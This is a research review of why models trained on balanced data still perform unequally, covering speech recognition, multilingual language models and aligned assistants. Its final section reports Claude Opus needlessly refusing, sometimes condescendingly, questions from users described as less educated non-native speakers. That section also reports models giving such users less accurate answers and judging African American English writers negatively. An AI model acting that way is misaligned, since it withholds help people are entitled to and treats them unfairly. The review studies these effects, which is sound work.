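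This makes it hard to defend the claim that the ideal share of women is 60% to 70%. On the harder LibriSpeech test set, which ElGhazaly's team also used, the standard deviation between Ginjala's seeds was 4.7% of the average error rate. Across ElGhazaly's eleven mixes, it was about 8%. The seed alone may not explain all of that variation, since the two systems differ. But each mix also contained different recordings, and Garnerin's balanced sets show how much the choice of speakers can matter. The irregular results are equally weak evidence that balance has no effect. A better test would be to train several models at each share, with different seeds and speakers.

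Increasing the training data from 460 to 960 hours weakened the seed's influence. The researchers compared the spread between seeds with the spread between compression levels for 30 combinations of group and measure. The spread between seeds was larger in 23 of them with 460 hours and in 6 with 960 hours. The larger set also included more difficult recordings, so its variety may have helped as much as its size. But the seed still explained about 71% of the variation in one accent gap at 960 hours, and the threshold for comparing ethnic gaps fell only from 0.30 to 0.28. The earlier increase from 100 to 460 hours had instead widened the spread between seeds by 37%.

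### Which sex does worse

*Twists, Humps, and Pebbles* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2024) tested Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T on 19 languages, repeatedly drawing equal numbers of test recordings from women and men. The disadvantaged sex changed with the language, the recogniser and the collection of recordings. On average, both recognisers did better on women in two of the three collections. This is evidence against women's voices being intrinsically harder to recognise, since recognisers should then do worse on women in most languages.

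In Arabic, for example, Whisper got more than 20% of the words wrong in about half of the men's recordings and 40% of the women's. In Dutch, the shares were equal for men and women. Average pitch, loudness and speaking rate usually differed between the sexes, but they rarely predicted the size of the gap, and neither did the kinds of words people used. Attanasio and colleagues could not check whether the make-up of the training data predicted the gap, because neither developer had published that information.

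Recognisers that transcribe phonemes instead of words show no consistent difference between women and men either. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Saha, Bao and Patwari, 2026) tested two of them on four speech collections. Women and men had similar error rates in three. In the fourth, one recogniser's error rate was 6.7 points higher for women, and the other's was higher for men, but not significantly.

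Studies disagree partly because their test data include different speakers. The creators of Fair-Speech reported a word error rate twice as high for men as for women, but Herron and colleagues point out that the men in the collection were far more likely to be African American. Because voices change little in middle age, Herron's team suggests treating a large gap between two middle-aged groups as a sign that the groups differ in something other than age.

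These results make it unlikely that one sex's speech is generally harder to recognise. Garnerin's recognisers, which were trained on balanced data, may have done worse on women because of the particular readers in LibriSpeech. The evidence of gaps for children and for people with certain accents is more consistent, although Herron's two studies of encoders rely heavily on the same collection of recordings.

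### Fifty languages with a similar number of clips

Languages can also differ in difficulty when they have similar amounts of data. In *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text*, Zolkepli (2026) fine-tuned 24 recognisers on 50 languages with little available recorded speech. The training set had at most 1,000 clips per language and 82 hours in total. It was not strictly balanced, because seven languages had fewer than 500 clips and clips varied in length. The models had also been trained on some of the languages before.

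The lowest character error rate that any model reached varied widely by language. It was about 1% for Haitian Creole, 25% for Breton and 37% for Tibetan. The number of clips had almost no correlation with a language's error rate (−0.09), but the limit on clips meant that most languages had similar numbers, so clip counts could explain little of the difference between them. More data still helped, as one model's average error rate fell from 39.3% to 18.2% when Zolkepli raised the limit from 25 clips per language to 1,000.

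How people made the recordings mattered more. Error rates were 7.4 points higher in the half of the languages with shorter clips, and 6.7 points higher in the half with more speakers. More speakers would normally help a recogniser handle new voices, but here having more of them probably reflects a different kind of recording. A few people reading long passages are easier to transcribe than many volunteers who each record a few seconds. When languages have equal numbers of clips, those with shorter clips also have fewer hours of training data.

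Six properties, including clip length, the number of speakers and the writing system, explained 36% of the variation between languages. That figure may be too high, since six irrelevant properties would explain about 12% of the variation among 50 languages by chance in an ordinary regression. The unexplained 64% includes errors in the transcripts, differences in the models' earlier training data and chance variation from testing on only 25 clips per language, so it doesn't measure intrinsic difficulty alone.

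Sharing a model also raised the average error rate. When Zolkepli trained one of the smaller recognisers on each language separately, using the same clips, the average error rate was 2.8 points lower than when it was trained on all 50 together. Only eight languages had lower error rates in the shared model.

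## Language models trained on equal amounts of text

Text is as hard to balance as speech. When a language model does worse in one language despite equal data, the first thing to check is whether "equal" meant equal bytes, tokens or content.

### Bytes, tokens and content

Computers usually store text in UTF-8, an encoding in which an English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two and a Chinese character three. Languages also need different numbers of characters to express the same content. Researchers measure the combined effect by counting the bytes in parallel text, which is the same content in several languages. A language's byte premium is its byte count divided by the English count.

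If a typical sentence takes 100 bytes in one language and its translation takes 250 bytes in another, a gigabyte holds 10 million sentences in the first language and 4 million in the second. A dataset with a gigabyte of each is balanced in bytes, but it has only two fifths as much content in the second language, which would need 2.5 gigabytes to match the first.

Real byte premiums can be even larger. Goldfish is a family of small language models, each trained on one language, with the amount of training data scaled by that language's byte premium. According to *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages* (2026), the Burmese model in the "5 MB" series was trained on 25 MB of raw text.

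Counting tokens instead of bytes does not solve the problem. A tokeniser splits text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary of character strings that were frequent in a sample of text. A common English word is often a single token, while a long Turkish word may become four or five. If a sentence takes 20 tokens in one language and 40 in another, a billion tokens hold half as many sentences in the second. The model's input also has a maximum length in tokens, so it can take in only half as much of the second language at once.

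Training on parallel text would equalise the content directly, but there is little of it. The main sources are parliamentary proceedings and religious texts, and collections that cover more languages contain less text. Most researchers therefore balance bytes or tokens, sometimes correcting for the byte premium.

### Why perplexity misleads across languages

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability of *P*, its surprisal is −log₂ *P*, measured in bits. A token with a probability of one half costs one bit, and a token with a probability of one eighth costs three. Adding up the bits over a text shows how well the model predicted it, and lower totals are better. The usual measure, perplexity, averages over tokens:

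perplexity = 2^(total bits / number of tokens)

A perplexity of 8 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The trouble is that the average depends on how many tokens the text was split into. Suppose two models each need 60 bits for the same sentence in their own languages:

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Total bits | 60 | 60 |
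| Tokens | 10 | 20 |
| Bytes | 100 | 250 |
| Perplexity per token | 64 | 8 |
| Bits per byte | 0.60 | 0.24 |

The models predicted the sentence equally well, but language B's model looks far better by perplexity because its tokeniser split the sentence into more tokens. It also looks better in bits per byte, a common alternative, because B's script uses more bytes. Of the three measures, only the total loss on the sentence is unaffected by the number of tokens or bytes.

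*Apples to Apples?* (2026) tests these measures on 50 small models, covering ten languages with five vocabulary sizes each. Each model trained on one language's part of a parallel collection, with about 20 million words per language. Perplexity fell as the number of tokens rose (correlation −0.93), and bits per byte fell as the number of bytes rose (−0.94), so both measures mostly reflected how the text was written and split into tokens. Total bits had no significant correlation with characters (−0.38), bytes (0.14) or tokens (−0.19). With only ten languages, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation, but the contrast between total bits and the other two measures is large.

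The same paper ranks four languages in BLOOM, a multilingual model whose developers published its training mix. BLOOM was trained on very little Russian, but Russian ranked first by perplexity because the tokeniser broke the unfamiliar script into many small pieces. Chinese ranked last by bits per byte, although it had the second-largest share of the training data among the four. Total bits ranked the languages in order of how much training data they had.

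Total bits also depend on the translation. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux, 2025) gives the example of a Spanish question about playing chess that can be translated into English as "Do you know how to play chess" or "Can you play chess". Both are valid, but one may be harder for a model to predict than the Spanish, and the other easier. *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations* (2026) uses several German versions of the same English sentences. The researchers sorted the versions of each sentence into sets from easiest to hardest, and the ranking of English and German depended on which set they used.

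*Apples to Apples?* replies that those versions included loose paraphrases, which can add or drop information. With two independent translations, English needed fewer bits than German even when the researchers picked the easier German version of every sentence. Rankings were unstable with 100 sentences or fewer but settled at around 500. This answers the objection for English and German, the only pair tested, if the translations are accurate. The faulty mathematics problems show that accuracy is not guaranteed.

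A faithful translation can contain more information than the original. English speakers almost always have to say whether a noun is singular or plural, while speakers of some other languages have to say how they know what they are reporting. Even a perfect model would need extra bits to predict such details, so a higher total number of bits can mean either that the model is worse or that the text contains more information.

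### Word endings as a source of difficulty

Researchers have argued since at least 2018 about whether some languages are harder to model than others when the content is the same. In *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?*, Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues (2018) trained a separate model for each of 21 European languages on the same speeches from the European Parliament. To compare the languages on one scale, they divided the total bits for each language by the number of characters in the English version.

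They suspected inflection, the changes in a word's form that mark grammar. English has two forms of the noun "book", while Turkish has at least twelve. For each language they counted the inflectional categories, such as the third-person singular in "talks". They then replaced every word with its dictionary form and trained the models again. These are the results for five of the languages, using a recurrent neural network that predicted one character at a time:

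| Language | Inflectional categories | Bits per English character | After removing inflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| German | 38 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Hungarian | 94 | 1.09 | 0.89 |
| Lithuanian | 152 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Finnish | 198 | 1.05 | 0.79 |

Across the 21 languages, those with more inflection tended to be harder to model (correlation 0.59). Removing the inflectional endings eliminated this correlation (−0.13) and made Finnish easier to model than English.

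The experiment shows that the endings made text harder to predict, but not why. The endings may carry extra information that no model could guess, which would be intrinsic difficulty. Or they may be predictable from the rest of the sentence, as when a verb has to agree with its subject, and the models failed to learn the pattern, which would be model-relative difficulty. Removing the endings removes both the information and the pattern, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Cotterell and colleagues left the question open.

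Several of the same researchers failed to reproduce the correlation a year later. Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, used better-tuned models and added 106 Bibles in 62 languages, for a total of 69 languages. They assumed that the bits needed for sentence *i* in language *j* follow

bits = nᵢ × e^(dⱼ) × random variation

where nᵢ is the amount of information in the sentence, shared by all its translations, and dⱼ is the difficulty of the language. A language whose *d* is 0.05 higher needs about 5% more bits for the same content. This method can also handle sentences that lack a translation in some languages.

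In the parliamentary speeches, the correlation with inflection fell to about 0.1 and was not significant. Finnish, previously an outlier, was now much easier to predict. Across the Bibles, *d* had a standard deviation of only 0.06 to 0.08, and the eleven German Bibles alone differed by about 0.05, so the translator's style mattered almost as much as the language.

The best predictor of a language's difficulty was the number of different words in the training text for models that read word fragments, and the text's length in characters for models that read characters. Much of the difficulty depended on the kind of model, since switching between the two changed almost every language's rank, though German stayed the hardest.

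Inflection may still contribute to the difficulty despite these results. Languages with more inflection also tended to have more distinct words in the parliamentary speeches (a correlation of 0.69), so the number of distinct words may be a better measure of inflection. Mielke and colleagues suggest that the Bibles were too short for a model to learn all the fragments needed for a language with a large vocabulary. If so, more text would reduce the difficulty, but languages with many word forms would need more of it than others.

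### Tokenisers and byte premiums

*Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (Arnett and Bergen, 2024) compares two broad types of language. Agglutinative languages such as Turkish build long words from many parts, each with one grammatical meaning. Fusional languages such as English and Spanish combine several meanings in one ending. The study used 1,989 small models, each trained on one of 252 languages. Among models trained on the same number of tokens, those for agglutinative languages had higher perplexity than those for fusional languages.

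They tested three explanations:

- **Tokenisers cut agglutinative words in the wrong places.** The opposite appeared to be true. In 22 languages, tokenisers found the boundary between stem and ending in 66% of agglutinative words and 53% of fusional ones.
- **Tokenisers work less efficiently for agglutinative languages.** Parallel texts took 3.5% more tokens on average, but this did not predict perplexity. How evenly the text used the vocabulary explained only a small part of the gap.
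- **Agglutinative languages had less data than it seemed.** In the Goldfish models, whose training data was scaled by byte premium, average perplexity was 143.6 for agglutinative languages and 132.6 for fusional ones. The difference was not significant (p = 0.077).

Arnett and Bergen concluded that the way a language builds words does not make it harder to model, and that the performance gap between languages came from unequal amounts of data.

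Poelman and colleagues dispute this. If there were no difference, a gap as large as the one in the Goldfish models would turn up in only about one experiment in 13, so the result does not rule out a real gap. Besides their byte counts, the Goldfish models also differed from the earlier ones in having larger vocabularies, tokenisers trained on far more than the earlier 10,000 lines of text, and a different set of languages. Any of these changes could have narrowed the gap. A fair test would be to train pairs of models that share a language, tokeniser and test text, and scale the data by byte premium for only one model in each pair.

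Arnett and Bergen's figures add to this doubt. The earlier models were trained on equal numbers of tokens, and agglutinative languages needed only 3.5% more tokens for the same content. Models for those languages were therefore trained on about 3% less content, which seems too little to explain a clear gap. The better tokenisers are at least as plausible an explanation for the improvement.

The test of word boundaries was also too lenient. It checked only the boundary between the stem and what follows, so a tokeniser that split "gathered" into eight single letters would get a perfect score. Agglutinative words also have boundaries between their endings, and Poelman and colleagues found that tokenisers missed these more often than the stem boundary in almost every language they checked.

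They propose that difficulty depends on how many different tokens can follow each token within a word. In the parliamentary speeches, the average was 2.1 for English, 4.0 for German and 7.1 for Finnish. The three agglutinative languages scored higher than all 18 fusional ones, though Estonian scored only 0.01 higher than Lithuanian. More possible continuations should make prediction harder, but the team did not test whether the measure predicts any model's performance. All three agglutinative languages also belong to one family, so they may share other features that affect difficulty.

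### Design choices or real difficulty

In their survey *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) mostly agree with Arnett and Bergen. They attribute much of the apparent difficulty to three design choices: how tokenisers segment words, how UTF-8 encodes scripts, and how much content each language actually contributes to training. In their view, morphology causes trouble mainly when a tokeniser breaks recurring word parts into arbitrary fragments, and they cite experiments in which tokenisers that kept those parts intact reduced the gaps. Children also learn every kind of language without lasting differences in skill, although they learn from speech and experience, which text-only models lack.

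Other results fit this view. The ranking of languages changed when Mielke and colleagues changed the model's units, and Finnish became easier with better tuning. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) trained separate models on English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili. Performance improved at similar rates as the models and datasets grew. Hindi and Swahili fell behind at the largest scales only because the researchers ran out of new text and had to repeat what they had. But similar rates of improvement can lead to different final levels, so this does not show that the languages are equally hard.

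The best evidence that a difference remains comes from models trained on parallel text. Cotterell, Mielke and their colleagues found gaps in two studies where every language had the same content, so byte premiums cannot explain them. German needed more bits than English in both studies, and again in the newer models in *Apples to Apples?*. Shani and colleagues rely heavily on studies in which a correction shrank the gaps but did not necessarily eliminate them. They also recommend measures per byte and per character, but *Apples to Apples?* found that the writing system strongly biases both.

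Design choices cause much of the difference between languages, and probably most of it for languages with high byte premiums or poor tokenisers. Some difference remains when the content is equal, at least between a few European languages, but nobody has shown whether it comes from the models or from extra information in the text. If it comes from extra information, it need not make the model less useful, because a model that cannot predict which optional details a German speaker will add may still answer questions in German as well as in English.

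### Many languages in one model

All the experiments on difficulty so far used a separate model for each language. Most large language models, however, learn many languages at once, and these languages share a limited number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). Adding languages can therefore lower performance on those the model already had, an effect known as the curse of multilinguality.

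Training a separate model for each language removes competition between languages but not differences in their intrinsic difficulty. Researchers can therefore distinguish the two effects by comparing separate models with a shared one, as Bell and Sagun did with images. Sharing a model can also help, because languages have words, names and grammar in common.

Longpre and colleagues measured both effects in 774 training runs, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. When they sampled languages evenly, the loss (average surprisal) for each language followed

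loss = L∞ + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β

where *K* is the number of languages, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens in the language being tested. L∞ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, and the other letters are constants estimated from the runs. The term with *N* grows with *K* because languages compete for parameters. The term with *D* shrinks with *K* because they teach each other.

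Training the same model on four languages instead of one, with the same amount of text per language, makes the first of these terms about 16% larger and the second about 5% smaller. To serve four times as many languages without losing performance, developers would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. Each language would then have 32% less text than before, and training on the other languages would make up the difference. By this estimate, the languages do compete, but only mildly, and a larger model reduces this competition more than extra data does.

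The formula describes an average, and some languages gain or lose more than others. Longpre and colleagues also trained models on pairs of languages and scored how much each helped the other, with zero meaning no effect and negative scores meaning interference. Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23 and pairs with different scripts −0.39. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, while Urdu and Pashto had clearly negative scores with every partner. The team measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training runs, but the results suggest that a language gets more from its equal share if the training data also includes close relatives.

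The benefit of training together can also be unequal within a pair of languages. French and Spanish benefited each other about equally, but Chinese and Farsi did not. English lost the most from sharing a model, probably because it benefited other languages more than they benefited it.

Performance fell much more on a more specialised task, converting informal spellings into standard ones. In *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026), performance on the average language peaked when models were trained on two or three languages, then fell by about 40% with 12, even though total training data grew with each language added. When the researchers capped the total, performance fell by about 52%. A shortage of data therefore made the decline worse but did not cause all of it. The researchers could not tell from this experiment whether the rest came from too few parameters per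 language or from languages interfering with each other.

Two other papers cast doubt on whether the number of languages is itself the problem. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space a model needs to represent languages well grows only with the logarithm of their number. Going from 100 languages to 1,000 would take about as much extra space as going from 10 to 100. Real models in the same paper still got worse as languages were added, so training does not find the efficient arrangement that the proof allows. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) attributes the decline to limited model size and to mixtures that give too much weight to languages with low-quality text. If that is right, raising a small language's share can do harm if it requires adding low-quality text.

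Some developers give models extra capacity with a "mixture of experts", a design in which only a few of many subnetworks process each token. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) tests this design with 64 model configurations and 26,300 measurements of loss in individual languages, holding the number of tokens per language equal. It reports that a model can perform well on average and still perform poorly in some languages.

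### Making up the shortfall by translation

If a language has too little text, developers can translate text into it from another language. Researchers have long suspected that translations use simpler wording than original writing and keep traces of the source language. Mielke and colleagues tested whether this makes translations easier to predict. In the parliamentary speeches, original sentences first seemed about 3% harder to predict than translated ones, but the models had trained mostly on translated text. When the researchers trained models on equal amounts of both, the difference disappeared.

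The result suggests that a model does best on the kind of text it was trained on, so a model trained on translations should do worse on original writing, which is what most users produce. Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, tested this by training small English models on web text that an AI model had translated from 24 languages. Translating into English let her compare the results with plentiful native text and use reliable tests. Every model had 125 million parameters and the same tokeniser, so their perplexities are comparable.

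The grammar test consisted of pairs of sentences, one correct and one not, and a model scored when it found the correct one more likely. The table compares native text with translations from Swedish, which gave the lowest perplexity on web text, and Ukrainian, which gave the highest among the languages with a full gigabyte:

| Training text | Perplexity, web text | Perplexity, news | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
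| Native English, 100 MB | 29.1 | 18.4 | 67.1% |
| Translated from Swedish, 100 MB | 38.2 | 21.1 | 67.7% |
| Translated from Ukrainian, 100 MB | 47.9 | 22.1 | 64.5% |
| Native English, 1 GB | 15.3 | 11.8 | 75.4% |
| Translated from Swedish, 1 GB | 21.0 | 14.2 | 74.4% |
| Translated from Ukrainian, 1 GB | 26.0 | 15.2 | 71.5% |

No model trained on translated text matched the perplexity of a model trained on the same amount of native English. The comparison on web text is biased towards the native models because their training text came from the same collection as the test, but these models also did better on news, travel and textbook writing from outside that collection. Grammar scores were close with 100 MB of training text, but with 1 GB the native model scored higher than every translated one.

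Translation looks much better as a way to get more text. For all 19 languages with enough data, a model trained on 1 GB of translations beat the model trained on 100 MB of native English on grammar and every perplexity test. A language with only 100 MB of its own text might therefore gain a lot from translations. Kunz did not test a mixture of native and translated text, which is what developers would use, but she cites earlier work in which adding translations from English helped models of Indian languages.

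Translation quality mattered most for perplexity. Language models trained on text that the AI model had translated more accurately had lower perplexity, with a correlation of about −0.85 between translation score and perplexity. Translation quality did not predict grammar scores, which at 1 GB depended more on how similar the source language's sentence structure was to that of English (a correlation of 0.61).

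The source texts also differed in subject and variety, so translation alone may not account for the whole gap. The native English sample contained about 836,000 different words, compared with 351,000 to 611,000 in the translated samples. Translation probably removed some variety, but the texts that were translated may also have been less varied to begin with.

AI models would probably translate worse into a language with little text than into English, because they know such languages less well. The translations would also keep the subjects of the source text, so a model could learn Zulu grammar from translated American web pages and still know little about the places, people and customs that Zulu speakers write about.

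## How aligned assistants treat different users, languages and contexts

Alignment training uses example conversations and human preferences to teach a pretrained language model to act as an assistant that follows instructions, answers honestly and declines harmful requests. This training can produce uneven alignment, in which the assistant's accuracy, refusals, tone or judgement vary with the user, language or setting.

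Most providers do not publish the make-up of their training data, so for most of these gaps, outsiders cannot tell whether imbalance is the cause. The best evidence comes from researchers who change the training data and retrain the model, as Anthropic has done for models that act on their own. Studies that use public data without retraining provide weaker evidence, and the main example is a study of hiring decisions. Most studies of users and languages rely only on the models' answers, which provide the weakest evidence of a cause.

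Some differences are desirable. A ten-year-old and a pharmacist who ask how a drug works should get different explanations. Other cases are harder to judge. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 framed its answer about the security of the US–Mexico border differently depending on the user's age, which raises the question of when such adaptation is acceptable. A wrong answer or a needless refusal is more clearly a fault.

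### Hiring decisions before and after alignment

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, had 29 language models choose between pairs of job candidates in 177 US occupations. Each CV included a short block stating the candidate's gender, race and whether they had a disability. The candidates in a pair also had different qualifications, so the team used a regression to separate the effects:

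log(odds of choosing candidate 1) = β × (difference in gender, race or disability) + effects of qualifications and order

Each model made 70,800 choices. In ten cases the team could compare an aligned model with a pretrained model of the same design. The published coefficients give the following chances of being chosen over an otherwise identical candidate. The last two columns express the same effects in months of work experience:

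| Candidate | Chance before alignment | Chance after alignment | Effect before, in months | Effect after, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, against a man | 50.6% | 53.2% | +3.3 | +3.8 |
| Black, against White | 50.5% | 52.4% | +2.4 | +2.9 |
| Disabled, against non-disabled | 49.1% | 47.8% | −4.4 | −2.6 |

According to Wang and colleagues, alignment increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the disability penalty by 152%. These percentages are large partly because the original effects were very small. The pretrained models also barely did the task, since qualifications explained almost none of their choices. If a model picks at random in three quarters of the pairs, every small effect shrinks to about a quarter of its size.

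Alignment increased the weight on each qualification by 235% to 352%. Much of the growth in the demographic effects may therefore come from models learning to do the task at all. Relative to work experience, the demographic advantages grew slightly and the disability penalty shrank. But when two candidates were equally qualified, the disabled one lost more often after alignment than before.

Human employers treat disabled and Black applicants more harshly. In the analysis of field experiments the team used for comparison, disabled applicants got 41% fewer positive responses than equally qualified applicants without a disability, and Black applicants got 32% fewer than White ones.

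Some CVs listed no work experience, which also hid the candidate's general skills. On these CVs, alignment also introduced an additional penalty for women, Black candidates and disabled candidates. This resembles the effect of noisy test scores, where a predictor relies more on the group when it has less information about the individual.

### How much the open data explains

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the data for Olmo-3, the only model family in the study with fully open training data. Of the 2,152,112 example conversations in that data, 110,295 concern safety. Disability came up in 4.6% of the safety conversations, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%.

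The differences were larger for more substantive items. Items about how people treat or should treat a group were 33% rarer for disability than for race, and 22% rarer than for gender. Items that argued for a group's equal standing were 40% rarer for disability than for race, and 34% rarer than for gender. A language model classified the items, but it agreed with human annotators on at least 98% of the items they checked.

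The team then measured how strongly a demographic label pushed Olmo-3-32B internally towards choosing a candidate. Averaged over the network's layers, alignment increased this push by 0.184 for race, 0.094 for gender and 0.049 for disability. At the final layer, which is closest to the decision, alignment reduced the push for disability by 0.083 but clearly increased it for race and gender.

Imbalance in the alignment data could therefore explain the treatment of disabled candidates, but the evidence is an association based on three groups and one dataset. The pretrained models already put disabled candidates at a disadvantage, so the alignment data did not create the penalty. It is also unclear why less coverage would increase it. If each supportive example made a model favour a group slightly more, a group with 60% as many examples should still gain something.

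There was also more of this material about race than about gender, yet women gained the larger advantage across the ten pairs of models. This is a weak objection because most of those models were trained on other data that outsiders cannot inspect.

The content of the examples may matter more than their number. Wang and colleagues point out that norms about race and gender usually call for identical treatment, while norms about disability often call for accommodation, such as adapted equipment. A model trained on such examples could learn to treat disability as relevant to a job, and adding more examples of the same kind might not help.

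In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) give another reason not to infer causes from counts of training examples. They studied unwanted traits that Google's Gemini picked up from example conversations written by another model. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the trait, but deleting the prompts did not. The trait evidently came from something more diffuse than the examples that seemed to be about it.

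A direct test, which Wang and colleagues did not run, would be to add examples about disability until the three groups had equal coverage, then train Olmo-3 again and repeat the hiring task. They also did not run a second version, which would be to keep the counts as they are and rewrite the examples.

### Stated race and written dialect

The CVs in the hiring study stated each candidate's race, but models behave differently when they can only infer race from how someone writes. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues compared the two situations in an influential 2024 study. According to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), models described African Americans fairly positively when the prompt named their race, but judged speakers of African American English negatively when it did not. The contrast was sharpest in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4.

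Newer models show the same prejudice. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) compared how 19 models from nine organisations rated texts in African American English and in standard American English. All 19 rated the African American English texts as less professional and their writers as less educated, and all these differences were statistically significant. All 19 also rated the writers as less employable, and the difference was significant for 14 models. Sixteen rated the writers as less intelligent, and the difference was significant for 11 of them.

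Some of the difference in professional tone could reflect where people use the dialect, since few write business letters in it, but the ratings of intelligence are harder to justify. Together with the hiring study, these results suggest that an aligned model could favour a CV containing the word "Black" but mark down a cover letter written in African American English.

Under-representation in the training data is a plausible cause. *Dialect vs Demographics* reports that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets, partly because filters meant to remove offensive or low-quality text remove it disproportionately. Mire and colleagues found that preference data also contains little of the dialect. In contrast, thousands of Olmo-3's safety examples mention race.

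Scarcity alone does not explain why the judgements are negative. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models on sentences with the same meaning in several kinds of English. The models linked both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives of the kind a landlord might use to describe a tenant. The stereotypes differed between the two varieties. Nigerian Standard English, which has high status in Nigeria, did better in some contexts.

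Nigerian Standard English is probably also scarce compared with American English, so the contrast suggests that prestige matters. The models may have learned the attitudes people express about each variety. If so, equal amounts of text in every dialect would not remove the prejudice while the attitudes in the text stayed the same.

### The same question from different people

An assistant can also treat users differently because of what they say about themselves. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short user biography before 1,817 multiple-choice questions. They compared the results from GPT-4, Claude Opus and the smallest Llama 3 model with and without the biography.

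On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate when the user's biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. On science exam questions, the drop in accuracy for less educated users was clear only for Claude Opus. Users who were both less educated and non-native speakers got the worst results overall.

Claude Opus also refused to answer almost 11% of the questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when the prompt included no user biography. The other two models showed no such increase. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of those Claude gave to less educated users. In some refusals, Claude said the question seemed to be outside the user's experience.

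The questions were the same for every user, and the models often gave some users correct answers to questions they got wrong for others. Harder questions and missing knowledge therefore cannot explain the gap, so this comparison is cleaner than most in medicine or speech.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that human feedback may be responsible. Annotators who know little about a topic may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, and a model trained on their choices may learn to give less accurate answers to users who seem similar to them. Training may also have taught Claude to withhold answers from inexpert users rather than risk misleading them. The team tested neither idea. Both effects could occur even with equal numbers of annotators from every level of education.

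The biographies were also exaggerated, as the researchers acknowledge, and few people introduce themselves that way before asking a question. The models are now more than two years old, and later tests have used different tasks. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) found that a user's education, wealth or disability had no significant effect on how three later models performed on tests of emotional reasoning. This comparison used only ten user profiles, so it could have missed small differences.

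*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) asked GPT-4 and a Llama model for career advice on behalf of eight identities. Neither model refused, but the tone and the amount of hedging varied. Career advice gives a model little reason to refuse anyone, so the lack of refusals is weak evidence about sensitive topics.

### Requests in less fluent English

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested whether 34 open-weight models give worse responses to less fluent English. They took real requests for writing help that users had made in Chinese and had a language model translate each one into English at different skill levels. They graded the translations from 1 to 4 on features such as content, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation).

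The models rarely copied spelling or grammatical mistakes into their answers, but poorly organised requests with a limited vocabulary tended to get answers with the same weaknesses. Each extra point on one of the features raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of 5, so moving from the lowest grade to the highest would add 0.12 to 0.42 points. For comparison, a model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher.

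Part of this gap may be intrinsic, because even a perfect assistant would have to guess what the user wants when a request contains little information. The judge, another language model, had an accurate translation of the original request, so it could mark an answer down for missing something the assistant never received.

Spelling and punctuation errors also mattered, even though they seldom remove much information. In a further comparison of requests with similar meanings, better mechanics, vocabulary and content still went with better answers, but better grammar did not. This suggests that the models also respond to fluency itself. The size of the effect is uncertain because the judge's scores agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of 0.55), and a model's imitation of learner English may differ from what real learners write.

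Zhou and colleagues studied only the first answer in each conversation. A user can ask for corrections, but someone who struggles with English will find this harder and may not notice what is wrong.

### Equal examples in unequal languages

Even if developers gave every language the same number of alignment examples, the gains might be unequal, because alignment training builds on what the model learned from unequal amounts of text in pretraining.

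Suppose a model understands 95% of requests in language A and 60% in language B. Before alignment, it correctly handles half of the requests it understands and none of the others. Alignment with equal numbers of examples in each language raises that share to 90% in both. The model then correctly handles 85.5% of all requests in A, up from 47.5%, and 54% in B, up from 30%. The gap has grown from 17.5 points to 31.5, although the training worked equally well in both languages on the requests the model understood.

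A model that misreads requests in B may both refuse harmless questions and answer others that it should decline.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found evidence that the effect of alignment examples depends on a model's earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, they trained models on documents about how an AI should behave, then on example conversations. Models trained on different documents could learn different values from identical conversations. The experiment did not compare languages, but the Swahili and English texts a model is trained on also differ in subject matter and attitudes.

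*NaijaFacts* (2026) offers evidence that the underlying gap between languages persists in recent models. It tested eight models on facts about Nigeria and other countries, and accuracy was higher in languages with more Wikipedia articles. To test whether the models knew the answers but could not express them in the smaller languages, the researchers kept the questions in four Nigerian languages but asked for answers in English. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points for Yorùbá and 0.5 for Pidgin, and fell by 0.9 for Hausa and 0.2 for Igbo.

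The experiment shows that expressing the answer was not the main problem, but it does not prove the paper's conclusion that a model that fails in Yorùbá has not learned the fact. The models may have misunderstood the questions, or stored the fact in a way that an English question retrieves but a Yorùbá one does not. Asking for the answer in English would fix neither problem, nor would more examples of how to phrase a polite or safe reply in Yorùbá.

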